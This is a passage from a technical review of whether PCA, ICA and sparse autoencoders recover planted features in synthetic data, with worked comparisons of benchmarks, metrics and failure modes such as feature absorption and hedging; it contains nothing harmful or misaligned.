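| PCA components | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Perpendicular pair at a random angle, on average | 0.90 | 0.87 |
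| ICA writing directions, with unlimited data | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ICA reading directions, compared by mistake | 0.87 | 0.87 |

PCA does worse than random axes here, and no perpendicular pair has an MCC below 0.68 with these two features. ICA finds both features exactly, but it gets the same MMCS as PCA in the last row because that row compares ICA's reading directions with the planted writing directions, which is an easy mistake to make.

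MCC has a weakness too. When there are more features than learned directions, it leaves out the unmatched features. Suppose there are 512 random features in 256 dimensions, and a method returns 256 directions, the most that PCA or standard ICA can. If these are exact copies of half the features, MCC is 1, because it averages over only the 256 matched pairs. MMCS is about 0.59, since each missing feature still has a cosine of about 0.19 with its closest direction by chance. If instead each direction lies halfway between two features, MCC falls to 0.71, but MMCS rises to 0.71 even though none of the directions matches a feature.

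Some papers also count a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity to a learned direction exceeds a fixed threshold. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, sets the threshold at 0.95, an angle of about 18 degrees, and requires a different learned direction for each feature. Such counts depend heavily on the threshold. In one of Plascencia's settings, about one of the 256 features had a match above 0.95, but 23 had a match above 0.90.

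How to interpret a given cosine also depends on the dimension and the size of the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions and SAEs with 3,200 latents. In 100 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of 3,200 such cosines is about 0.35, so a dictionary of random directions would have an MMCS of about that size. With 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, the chance level is 0.19.

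### The first test of SAEs

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge ran the first influential test of this kind in 2022, at the AI company Conjecture. They wanted to know whether a plain SAE with an L1 penalty would find planted features in superposition. They thought it might well learn the wrong directions and still reconstruct the data accurately.

The planted features were 512 random directions in 256 dimensions. On average 5 features were active in a sample, each with a strength between 0 and 1. Some features were more frequent than others, and the sampling procedure was also meant to make certain features occur together. It drew from a multivariate normal distribution with a random covariance matrix and converted each coordinate to its percentile. It then reduced these numbers exponentially with the feature's index, rescaled them to sum to 5 on average, and used them as the features'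 probabilities of being active.

A reader asked why the tests did not use directions from a small network trained to put features into superposition. The researchers answered that such networks spread their features about as far apart as possible, and that random directions in 256 dimensions come close to the same arrangement and are much easier to generate.

The SAE recovered the planted features almost completely when its penalty was in the right range, which was about 0.03 to 0.3 with 512 latents. When the penalty was weaker, the SAE could still reconstruct the data well but its directions were wrong, so low reconstruction error did not show that it had recovered the features. When the penalty was too strong, too few latents were active.

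The size of the dictionary mattered less. SAEs with one to eight times as many latents as features still recovered nearly all the features, and MMCS fell only slowly as the dictionary grew. This was encouraging because the number of features in a real network is unknown, and guessing too high is safer than guessing too low.

Larger dictionaries seemed to need stronger penalties, which made the search for good settings harder. One commenter found this odd and suspected that the loss depended on the dictionary size somewhere. It did. With a coefficient $\alpha$ and $J$ latents, the loss was

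$$\frac{1}{256}\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 + \frac{\alpha}{J}\sum_i f_i .$$

Doubling the number of latents therefore halved the penalty on each unit of activity, so $\alpha$ had to double to keep the penalty the same. One of the three researchers later called the division by $J$ a mistake and credited a collaborator on Cunningham and colleagues' project with spotting it.

Other researchers, including one at Anthropic, soon replicated the toy result, and some released code because Conjecture's was proprietary. There is therefore solid evidence that a plain L1 SAE finds more features than there are dimensions on this kind of data. The following year, Bricken et al. and Cunningham et al. used close variants of the method on language models.

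### Choosing a dictionary without the answer

The true features of a real model are unknown, so researchers can't use MMCS to choose the penalty and dictionary size. The Conjecture researchers looked for substitutes that they could first check on the toy data.

One was the number of dead latents, which never activate on any input. In the toy data, dead latents almost never appeared while the dictionary was no larger than the set of planted features. They appeared when the dictionary or the penalty became too large. The largest dictionary without dead latents had exactly 512 latents, at a penalty of 0.177, well inside the range where recovery was good.

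The training losses were also a clue to recovery, which was high over the range of penalties where both the reconstruction loss and the L1 loss stayed roughly constant. Above that range, the reconstruction loss jumped.

The most interesting substitute was the MMCS between two learned dictionaries of different sizes. If the smaller one has the right number of latents, both contain the true features and the score is high. If it has too few, its directions are mixtures of features with no counterpart in the larger dictionary. If it has too many, its dead latents match nothing in the larger dictionary. The score should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary is the right size, and in the toy data it did.

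This argument assumes that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so two dictionaries will rarely share an error. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this on similar data, with 512 features in 256 dimensions but 36 active at a time. They trained pairs of TopK SAEs with 512 latents and the correct value of $k$. The more closely a latent matched one in the other SAE, the more closely it tended to match a planted feature (correlation 0.625).

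But each SAE also had a group of latents that closely matched latents in the other SAE but resembled no planted feature. There were about 15 of these in some runs and about 5 in others, probably depending on the random starting weights. They were active much less often than other latents, so an experimenter could filter many of them out by frequency. Still, two SAEs can share errors even when the right dictionary is well defined. Agreement between them is useful evidence about a dictionary as a whole, but it does not prove that any one latent is correct.

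The substitute measures gave no clear answer on a language model. The Conjecture researchers trained a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters and fitted SAEs to its MLP activations, which have 1,024 dimensions. In the layer they presented as typical, no latents were dead even in a dictionary of 102,400, and the losses had no clear peak to indicate a dictionary size. The MMCS between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4. That is well above the roughly 0.14 that 102,400 random directions would reach in 1,024 dimensions, but too low for both dictionaries to contain the same set of features.

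They mentioned, with many caveats, that the model might represent more than 100,000 features. One of them later regretted giving a number, because readers took it more seriously than he had intended. He also strongly suspected that the SAEs had not trained for long enough. A follow-up had more promising results, though only on extremely small models. Their list of possible reasons for the mismatch also included noise in real activations, and features better described by a spread of directions than by a single one.

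### Was the toy data too easy?

Several commenters objected that planting only twice as many features as dimensions was too favourable. At that ratio the features interfere with each other very little, whereas a real network might have many times more features than dimensions. The Conjecture researchers agreed and thought this probably explained much of the difference between the toy data and the language model.

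Another commenter noticed that the recipe correlates the features' probabilities of being active, and not their activity directly. Once the probabilities are set, each feature is active or inactive independently of the others. This leaves very little correlation. Even with a fresh draw of the probabilities for every sample, and two features whose percentiles $U$ are always identical, the two are active together only

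$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[U^2]}{\mathbb{E}[U]^2} = \frac{1/3}{1/4} = \frac43$$

times as often as independent features would be. Words and topics in real text are often tied together far more strongly than that. In this respect too, the toy data were closer to ICA's assumption of independence than the description suggests.

Plascencia ran a harder test, with 256 features in 64 dimensions and strengths between 1 and 2. It was designed to study nested features, where one feature is active only if another is, but some of the data had no nesting. Each sample had an average of 8 active features without nesting, and about 4 when every feature belonged to a nested pair. Across ten combinations of nesting, penalty and dictionary size, none of 200 L1 SAEs recovered all the features. The median feature's closest match had a cosine similarity between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings, compared with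 about 0.35 by chance.

Reconstruction was still nearly perfect. On the data without nesting, about 123 of the 256 latents were active on each sample on average, compared with 8 planted features. With that many directions, an SAE can reproduce almost any vector in 64 dimensions without having found the features. Doubling the amount of training hardly changed the result in the setting where recovery was best. The usual small-batch training, which Plascencia used for another 3,300 fits over a wider set of conditions, also made little difference. Doubling the number of latents to 512 helped more than any change in penalty or nesting, but the share of features with a match above 0.95 was still under 4%.

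Plascencia's test differed from Conjecture's in more than the ratio of features to dimensions, so that ratio may not explain the whole failure. Plascencia's data had an average of 4 to 8 active features in 64 dimensions, while Conjecture's had an average of 5 in 256, so active features interfered with each other much more in a typical Plascencia sample. If both losses are rescaled so that the squared error has a weight of one, the penalties that worked for Conjecture are about 0.015 to 0.15 per unit of latent activity, while Plascencia's sweep covers 0.0002 to 0.02. Plascencia's larger feature strengths also make any given penalty weaker relative to the squared error. Most of the sweep therefore falls in the range where Conjecture also saw good reconstruction but poor recovery. Stronger penalties might do better, although recovery already got worse from Plascencia's second-strongest penalty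 to the strongest.

### PCA and ICA on the same planted data

The tests of PCA against ICA are small and come from other fields. Ridgeway made images of 11 by 11 pixels with one black rectangle on the left and another on the right. The rectangles' positions vary independently, and the dataset contains every combination once. PCA and FastICA both describe all the variation with four components. Judged by eye, each ICA component affects only one side of the image, while the PCA components mix the two sides. PCA mixes them because both sides vary in the same way and by the same amount, which again ties the eigenvalues.

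The test has no numerical score. ICA only partly recovers the features. It separates the left factor from the right one, but it represents the two factors with four components instead of one for each.

Hinrich, Nielsen and colleagues (2018) report a quantitative test on simulated brain imaging data in *Scalable Group Level Probabilistic Sparse Factor Analysis*. They simulated three subjects, each with three signals over 25 time points. Three spatial maps set how strongly each signal appears at each of 1,000 points in the brain. The points in the brain correspond to tokens, the 75 time points (25 per subject) to dimensions, and the map entries to coefficients. About half the entries of each map are zero and the rest are Gaussian, which gives them an excess kurtosis of 3. The signals are Gaussian over time, so ICA, which relies on non-Gaussian structure, can only use the maps.

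Hinrich and colleagues compared the estimated maps with the planted ones for PCA, ICA and two versions of a Bayesian factor model, one with a preference for sparse maps and one without. ICA and the sparse model did best. The factor model did worse without the sparsity preference, which fits the theory that sparsity and non-Gaussianity identify the same directions when there are few features. However, the test had no superposition, with only 3 features in 75 dimensions, and a sparse factor model is not an SAE.

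When there are more features than dimensions, the relevant comparison is with overcomplete ICA. *Likelihood-Free Overcomplete ICA and Applications in Causal Discovery* (2019) compares several such algorithms on planted mixing matrices, but only with each other. It starts the search from the true matrix plus a large amount of noise to avoid poor local optima. Nobody could do that with a language model, so the reported errors are weak evidence of how well these algorithms would work there.

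Livezey, Bujan and Sommer (2016) came closest to testing all the methods, in *Learning overcomplete, low coherence dictionaries with linear inference*. They planted weakly overlapping features in 32 dimensions, with a fixed number active per sample, and fitted several kinds of overcomplete ICA alongside classical sparse coding. To score recovery, they paired learned and planted directions one to one, took the median angle between them, and rescaled it so that 0 is perfect and 1 is chance.

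With 64 features and 12 active at a time, every method recovered the features well at its best setting. As the number of features grew, all the ICA methods eventually failed, but sparse coding continued to succeed. ICA also did worse when fewer features were active at once, which is surprising because it relies on sparse data. Sparse coding did well throughout.

Part of the trouble was how overcomplete ICA tries to prevent duplicate directions. Standard ICA prevents them by requiring orthogonality, which is impossible with more than $d$ components. A common substitute penalises the sum of the squared cosines between all pairs of directions, but Livezey and colleagues proved that this does not prevent duplicates. If one of two identical pairs of perpendicular axes in the plane is turned by an angle $\theta$, the squared cosines between any one direction and the other pair add up to $\cos^2\theta+\sin^2\theta=1$,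 so exact duplicates get the same penalty as evenly spread directions. Fourth powers solve this problem because $\cos^4\theta+\sin^4\theta$ depends on the angle, which is also why they identify features. ICA did better with the fourth-power penalty than with the squared one, but it still failed when there were too many features.

The remaining difficulty is probably interference, which ICA's linear readout cannot fully remove when there are more features than dimensions. Sparse coding instead solves a small optimisation problem for each sample, in which each feature's activation depends on how much of the data the other features account for. An SAE's one-pass encoder is between the two, so an SAE might not match sparse coding's success.

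| Planted test | Features and dimensions | Methods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridgeway | 2 factors in 121 pixels | PCA, ICA | ICA separates the factors, PCA mixes them |
| Hinrich and colleagues | 3 in 75 | PCA, ICA, sparse factor model | ICA and the sparse model do best |
| Livezey and colleagues | 64 or more in 32 | Overcomplete ICA, sparse coding | Sparse coding still works after ICA fails |
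| Conjecture | 512 in 256 | L1 SAE | Nearly complete recovery |
| Plascencia | 256 in 64 | L1 SAE | No full recovery in 200 fits |

No published experiment appears to have run PCA, ICA and an SAE on the same planted features. On data like Conjecture's, PCA and standard ICA would miss at least half of the 512 features, because they return at most 256 directions. It is much less clear whether the directions ICA returned would be true features or mixtures of them. This matters for real models, where even an incomplete list of true features would be valuable.

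### When SAEs find combinations

A different kind of toy experiment, motivated by a concern about the L1 penalty, seemed to show SAEs failing at very small scale. Suppose two orthogonal features are often active together, each at strength 1. Using two separate latents gives an L1 penalty of $1+1=2$, while using one latent for the combination gives $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. An SAE might therefore learn one latent for "red circle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "circle".

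In 2024 a group of researchers tested the recovery of planted features using two colours and two shapes, with exactly one colour and one shape in every sample. They trained a small network, of the kind Elhage and colleagues studied, to compress the four features into two dimensions. The network placed the two colours at opposite ends of one line and the two shapes at opposite ends of a perpendicular line. SAEs trained on these two-dimensional activations mostly learned the diagonals, each of which represents a combination of one colour and one shape. This happened both when the colour and shape always had equal strength and when their strengths were independent, and the SAEs found the combinations even more cleanly in the independent case.

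A commenter replied that this was a success, because the SAE receives only points in a plane, and nothing in those points distinguishes the researchers' chosen features from any other set of axes. Another commenter argued that the diagonals described the data better because they allow smaller activations. The researchers accepted that the features they had called true were not the true ones in the equal-strength data.

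The replies are right about that dataset. All its points lie on the two diagonals, so a dictionary of the four combinations can describe every sample with one active latent. No other dictionary of four directions can, and an SAE that finds the combinations has recovered the features of the data.

With independent strengths, the points fill a square whose sides are parallel to the colour and shape lines. A square does not look the same from every angle, so the data contain information about the planted axes. PCA cannot use this information because the variance is equal in all directions. (One reply called the diagonals the principal components, but all directions tie for variance in both datasets.) ICA can recover the planted axes because positions along the two lines are independent and non-Gaussian. Excess kurtosis is $-1.2$ along the planted lines and $-0.6$ along the diagonals, so a search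 for the largest absolute excess kurtosis returns colour and shape.

The L1 penalty, by contrast, is lower for the diagonals. If strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, describing a sample by its colour and shape gives an average penalty of 1, and describing it by the diagonals gives $\tfrac{2\sqrt2}{3}\approx0.94$. An SAE that learns the combinations is therefore minimising its loss correctly. These data are not sparse, because every sample has a colour and a shape, and without sparsity the SAE's loss does not favour the planted features.

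## Do sparse autoencoders still recover planted features when the data are realistic?

Some features of real text are probably thousands of times more common than others. Features also tend to occur together, and some, like "dog", are special cases of others, like "animal". Two benchmarks from 2026 build some of these properties into planted data and test the SAE designs that have largely replaced SAEs trained with an L1 penalty.

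### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Anton Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. This ratio of 32 features per dimension is about the same as the ratio of latents to dimensions in many SAEs for language models. Each sample had 20 active features on average, with strengths around 1. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data, so a wrong guess at the number of features or their sparsity cannot explain a failure.

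In a version of the data where all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents in every sample, which leaves training less room to find other solutions. This is plausible but a little surprising, because the number of active features varies between samples, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. TopK did better than BatchTopK even though only BatchTopK can adapt to this variation.

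The task is hard even for an SAE that already has the right directions. If every active feature has strength 1, projecting a sample onto the direction of an absent feature gives a value with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{20}\times0.1\approx0.45$. The projection then exceeds 1 for about 40 of the 3,180 absent features and about 10 of the 20 present ones. No other linear readout does much better, because the features are spread evenly over all directions. TopK's success shows that the data still contain enough information to find the features, so the other three designs must have failed for another reason.

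In the other version, the features' frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them frequent ones. Matryoshka recovered slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most frequent ones.

Explained variance hardly reflects this difference in recovery. In these data, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of feature activity, and the most frequent 43% account for almost 99%. If each SAE recovered roughly the most frequent features, TopK had correct directions for nearly all the activity, while the other designs had them for only about half. The other designs explained just as much variance, so they must have reconstructed the rest of the activity with directions that don't match the planted features.

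### A benchmark with correlated and nested features

David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso designed *SynthSAEBench* to include more of the structure that real activations might have. Its standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active per sample. The program generates each sample in four steps:

1. It draws a set of correlated Gaussian numbers, one per feature, and activates each feature whose number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds give the features a Zipfian distribution of frequencies, in which a few are common and most are rare. The range is from 40% down to 0.05%.
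2. It switches off every child feature whose parent is inactive. About two thirds of the features belong to trees in which each parent has up to four children, and only one child of a parent can be active at a time.
3. It draws a strength for each active feature, and makes a child stronger when its parent is strong.
4. It adds up the active features and a constant vector.

Unlike in Conjecture's recipe, the correlations here apply to the features' activity itself. The program also raises the children's initial probabilities to compensate for samples in which their parents are inactive. Plascencia did not do this, so nesting a feature in that test also made it 32 times rarer, and the effects of nesting and rarity are hard to separate.

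The SAEs had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they believe SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features. They measured explained variance, MCC and F1. For F1, they treated each latent as a detector for the planted feature closest to it. Precision is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

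| SAE design | Explained variance | MCC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pursuit, which selects latents one at a time | Highest | Low | Low |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU, nearly equal | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| Matryoshka | Low | Highest | Highest, about 0.88 at best |

In a variant with deeper trees, SAEs with an L1 penalty did poorly on all three measures, and the other designs ranked in the same order. But when the strength of each feature varied widely, SAEs with an L1 penalty had the best MCC. More variation in strength raised MCC for every design but lowered F1, probably because strong activations make a direction easier to learn, while weak ones are hard to tell from interference.

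For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained supervised linear probes on the 4,096 most frequent features and got an average F1 of 0.974, so a linear readout can detect these features well when it has labels to learn from. This is only roughly comparable to the SAE's 0.88, which averages over whichever features its latents happened to match.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAE designs on the same benchmark and got a different order.

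| SAE design | Explained variance at L0 = 20 | MMCS at L0 = 20 | Explained variance at L0 = 100 | MMCS at L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

They read these results as more evidence that SAEs can reconstruct well without recovering features. They are right in absolute terms, since an SAE can have an explained variance of 0.89 and an MMCS of 0.49. But the designs that reconstruct better here also recover features better, with one tiny exception, so explained variance would have been a decent guide for choosing between designs.

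Matryoshka comes last in this table, though it came first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test. The two groups probably did not train comparable SAEs, so the two tests together don't show which design recovers the most features. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, each latent would have to be the closest match for four features on average. A single direction can have an average cosine of at most 0.5 with four orthogonal features, and perhaps 0.6 with four that overlap as much as these do. An MMCS of 0.825 over all the features therefore requires a much larger dictionary, unless Korznikov and colleagues averaged over something else, such as the latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also gave their Matryoshka SAEs a modified auxiliary loss to revive inactive latents, which improved the results.

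### Why rarity, hierarchy and correlation lead to wrong directions

Rare features contribute little to the loss. If an SAE ignores a feature of strength 1 that is active with probability $p$, the average squared error rises by about $p$. In the data with unequal frequencies, this increase is about 0.06 for the most common feature and 0.000003 for the rarest, a factor of 20,000. The gradient that would move a latent towards the rarest feature is weaker by about the same factor. A latent can therefore often reduce the loss more by slightly improving the reconstruction of several common features than by learning a rare one.

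Hierarchy causes a different error even when there are enough latents. Let $g_1$ stand for "animal" and $g_2$ for "dog", two orthogonal features of strength 1, where "dog" is active only when "animal" is. An SAE with the true directions needs both latents on every dog sample. Now replace the "dog" direction with a combination of the two:

$$d_1=g_1,\qquad d_2=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(g_1+g_2).$$

An ordinary encoder can compute the activations for this dictionary:

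$$f_1=\mathrm{ReLU}\big((g_1-g_2)\cdot x\big),\qquad f_2=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sqrt2\,g_2\cdot x\big).$$

Only the first latent is active on other animals, and only the second is active on dogs. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases. On dog samples, L0 falls from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty falls as in the "red circle" example, so the wrong dictionary has a lower loss than the right one. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but it can use the freed latent to represent something else in the sample.

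Chanin and colleagues called this feature absorption in earlier work. The latent for "animal" has become a latent for "animal except dog", which someone looking at its top examples might easily miss. If a quarter of the animals are dogs, its recall is 75% and its F1 is 0.86, even though its direction is correct. The latent for "dog" detects dogs perfectly, but its direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with the true "dog" feature.

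Matryoshka SAEs discourage absorption because their smallest inner dictionary has to reconstruct each sample by itself. If it has room for "animal" but not for "dog", the "animal" latent must also be active on dogs, or the inner reconstruction gets worse. This would explain why the design does well on data with many parent and child features. Korznikov and colleagues' own synthetic data have no such features, so the nested dictionaries have no hierarchy to use.

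Absorption does not always occur. Plascencia looked for latents that closely matched a combination of two planted features and found none in any of the fits, even when every feature belonged to a parent-child pair. In theory, the lowest-loss solution for two nested features combines them, so training evidently did not reach it. Combining them would also have lowered the loss only slightly, since a child was active on only 1 in 32 of its parent's activations. These SAEs also learned few of the planted directions, so they had little to combine.

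Correlation does the most damage when there are too few latents. Suppose two orthogonal features of strength 1 share a single latent, which is active with value 1 exactly when feature 1 is. The best decoder bias is then the average sample when the latent is inactive. The best decoder direction is the difference between the average samples with and without feature 1:

$$d \;\propto\; g_1+\big[P(2\mid 1)-P(2\mid \text{not }1)\big]\,g_2 .$$

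If the features are independent, the bracket is zero and the latent learns $g_1$. If feature 2 is active on 50% of the samples with feature 1 and on 10% of the others, the latent learns $g_1+0.4\,g_2$ and its cosine with the true feature falls to 0.93. This tilt, called feature hedging, reduces the error because feature 2 has no latent of its own. Hedging can occur often in an SAE with 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, and in the small inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE.

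When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlations between features stronger, F1 fell slightly and explained variance rose for every design except Matryoshka, whose decline they attributed to inactive latents. Hedging would produce this pattern, because correlated features are easier to reconstruct with shared latents. Stronger correlations had a small effect compared with superposition, and MCC did not change consistently.

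### The encoder's amortisation gap

An SAE could also make mistakes because its one-step encoder is less accurate than sparse coding, which runs a separate search on each sample. O'Neill and colleagues call this difference in accuracy the amortisation gap.

Their proof that the gap exists works much like the three-line example. Each latent must be correct both when its feature is active alone and when it is active with any other feature, so its encoder row must be orthogonal to every other feature. This is possible for all latents only if the features are linearly independent, which they can't be when there are more features than dimensions.

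The theorem concerns perfect accuracy on every possible sparse sample, so it doesn't rule out an encoder that is right on most samples. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge earlier proofs that a one-step encoder can do this on random data if its weights start close to the true dictionary.

To measure the gap, they planted 16 features in 8 dimensions, with exactly 3 active per sample. They trained encoders on the true coefficients and scored them with an MCC computed from correlations between true and estimated coefficients. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network with at least one extra hidden layer, scored up to about 0.1 higher than the SAE's encoder, and its advantage was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When they instead fixed the true dictionary and trained the encoders to reconstruct the data, the MLP was again better than the SAE, and optimising the coefficients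 separately for each sample was best.

When both the dictionary and the coefficients were unknown, as they usually are, sparse coding estimated the coefficients over 10% better than the other methods. Sparse coding and the MLP learned directions that were about 10% closer to the planted ones than the SAE's. Sparse coding beat the SAE for nearly every combination of the numbers of features, dimensions and active features that O'Neill and colleagues tried. With Zipfian frequencies, all the methods did worse, scoring 0.5 to 0.6 instead of 0.7 to 0.8, and sparse coding's lead shrank.

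Not all of that lead is due to the encoder. The planted coefficients were both positive and negative, and sparse coding can represent both, but a ReLU latent cannot be negative. A latent that reproduced the positive coefficients perfectly and returned zero for the negative ones would have a correlation of only 0.73 with the true coefficient. This does not affect the comparison between the SAE and the MLP if both end in a ReLU, so the MLP's advantage is better evidence for the gap. The main tests also used only 1,024 training samples, and O'Neill and colleagues did not optimise their implementations much.

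### Matching Pursuit SAEs

If the one-step encoder is the problem, selecting latents one after another should help. A Matching Pursuit SAE does this without a separate encoder. It starts with the activation vector as its residual $r$, finds the latent direction with the largest dot product, and subtracts that component:

$$i=\arg\max_j\, d_j^\top r,\qquad r\leftarrow r-(d_i^\top r)\,d_i .$$

It repeats this $k$ times, and training minimises the squared length of what is left. In *SynthSAEBench*, these SAEs had no inactive latents and the best reconstruction of any design, but poor MCC and F1.

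This can happen because each update step reduces the squared error by exactly $(d_i^\top r)^2$, whether or not the corresponding feature is present. Any overlap with the residual therefore reduces the error, and superposition makes large accidental overlaps more common. For example, among 4,096 random directions in 256 dimensions, the one closest to a random residual has a cosine similarity of about 0.22 with it, so one step removes about 5% of the squared error. With the same number of directions in 1,536 dimensions, one step removes less than 1%.

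Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by varying the dimension between those two values while keeping the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, and so more interference, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance, but their MCC and F1 fell. The other SAEs explained less variance. They describe the Matching Pursuit result as overfitting the superposition noise. The SAE has learned directions that are good for approximating activation vectors in general but are not features. This differs from the usual sense of overfitting, memorising the training data, which is unlikely with this many samples.

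They suggest that this is why simple encoders are so hard to beat in practice, despite the amortisation gap. That may be too general, since O'Neill and colleagues, and Nelson and colleagues with their five-step encoder, got better directions from iterative encoders on planted data. Dictionary size is a likely reason for the difference. Those experiments had as many latents as planted features, so a more accurate encoder could find the right ones. A dictionary with 4,096 latents for 16,384 features has no correct latent for most of them, so a greedy search uses whichever latents overlap with the missing features. Training a Matching Pursuit SAE with 16,384 latents on the same data would test this explanation.

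### What PCA and ICA would probably return

None of these tests included PCA or ICA, so we don't know whether SAEs recover more planted features than these methods, which need much less compute, when the data are large and realistically structured. Theory gives some idea of what to expect.

On Korznikov and colleagues' data, both methods return at most 100 directions, or 3% of the number of features. PCA would probably find none of the features. When the features are equally frequent, variance is nearly the same in every direction, and the small differences depend on where random features crowd together. When frequencies are unequal, even the most common feature adds only about 0.06 to a variance that averages 0.2 per direction, too little to stand out.

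ICA has slightly more signal to use. In the equal-frequency data, if active features have strength 1, excess kurtosis is about 0.28 along a planted feature and 0.14 along a random direction. A single feature's coefficient has an excess kurtosis of about 155, but the other 3,199 features mask nearly all of it. A million samples are enough to measure the difference along a given direction, but a search over all directions could still settle on peaks that arise by chance.

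The orthogonality constraint also limits ICA here. Whitening changes these data very little, so ICA's axes must be nearly orthogonal, but 100 random features in 100 dimensions are not. For a typical set of 100 features, the best orthogonal axes have an average cosine of about 0.85 with the features. ICA might match fewer features more closely, but it could not match a full set of 100 exactly.

Even so, the comparison would be interesting if ICA had modest success. On the equal-frequency data, BatchTopK found 3 features above a cosine of 0.8, and ICA might find more. On the unequal-frequency data, the sparse autoencoders recovered 7 to 9% of the features, or roughly 220 to 290, which is less than three times the most that ICA could return.

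PCA might do better on *SynthSAEBench*. Its most frequent feature has a variance of about 6, while the average over all directions is less than 1. The first few principal components could therefore lie close to the most frequent features, because those features are nearly orthogonal and differ in variance. Later components would be mixtures of features, because the variances are closer together.

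ICA would probably find a different group of features. If a feature contributes a share $s$ of the variance along its direction and has excess kurtosis $\kappa$, it adds about $\kappa s^2$ to the excess kurtosis along that direction. Very common features have low or negative $\kappa$, and very rare ones have a tiny $s$. By a rough calculation, the contribution peaks at about 4 for features active on 3% of samples and is only about 0.5 for those active on 0.1%. ICA could return up to 768 directions, so it might recover a useful number of features of intermediate frequency. However, parent and child features are strongly dependent, and it is hard to predict how much that would hurt recovery.

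The experiment would take little compute, because the generator produces 100 million samples in about five minutes on one GPU. It would need to count recovered features as well as measure MCC, since MCC leaves out the features for which ICA has no directions.

### Are synthetic data an easier test than real models?

Both groups argue that SAEs should do at least as well on their data as on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues say that a more realistic setting could only be harder, since most SAEs failed even with independent features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a best case because every feature is a single direction by construction. They blame the SAEs and their training rather than the assumption that features are linear.

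The argument is right about linearity. If a real model represents some concepts along curves or across several dimensions, an SAE has a problem on real activations that it does not have on planted data. But SAEs can also fail on planted data, where the features are linear, so nonlinear features are not needed to explain poor results.

But planted data can be harder in other ways. According to sparse recovery theory, as summarised by O'Neill and colleagues, identifying $K$ active features out of $m$ requires roughly $K\ln(m/K)$ dimensions, up to a constant. Dividing this number by the actual dimension gives a rough measure of how crowded the data are.

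| Data | Features $m$ | Dimensions $d$ | Active $K$ | $K\ln(m/K)/d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 512 | 256 | 5 | 0.09 |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.27 |
| Plascencia, without nesting | 256 | 64 | 8 | 0.43 |
| *Sanity Checks* | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 1.0 |

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B, which have 2,304 dimensions. The SAEs had 73,728 latents, with 80 to 320 active at a time. If the model had as many features as the SAEs had latents, and as many active at a time, the ratio would be between 0.24 and 0.76. With 160 active, it would reach 1 only if the model had about 290 million features. Their planted data are therefore probably more crowded than real activations, although nobody knows how many features the model has or how many are active at a time.

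A similar calculation by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso weakens their own claim. They estimate that features in their benchmark overlap about as much as a billion features would in 2,000 dimensions, and much more than trillions of features would in modern models, which have more dimensions. Realistic structure can also make the task easier. For example, when only one child feature of each parent can be active at a time, fewer features interfere with each other.

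A poor score on these benchmarks is a reason to doubt an SAE's directions, but it doesn't prove that the same design fails on a language model. Good scores don't reliably carry over to language models either. TopK recovered nearly every feature in the equal-frequency data, but Korznikov and colleagues found no comparable advantage for it on real activations, where SAEs with partly random weights scored nearly as well.

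## Were PCA and ICA directions as interpretable as SAE features in the first language model tests?

Researchers can measure recovery only on planted features, so the first comparisons of PCA, ICA and SAEs on language models measured interpretability instead. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues fitted all three methods to the activations of Pythia-70M and used other language models to test how interpretable the resulting directions were. SAE latents scored far higher than PCA or ICA directions in the early layers, but the gap narrowed with depth. ICA was about level with SAEs by layer 4, and SAEs had little advantage over any of the alternatives in layer 5, the last of the six.

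Liu and Han argue that researchers have underestimated ICA, partly because tests like this one implemented it poorly. It is hard to judge how much the ranking depends on such implementation choices without knowing how the scoring works.

### Scoring a direction with language models

The scoring method comes from OpenAI. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to write explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, and then to test them. If an explanation is right, a reader who has seen nothing else should be able to predict where the neuron is active. Cunningham and colleagues applied the same idea to directions:

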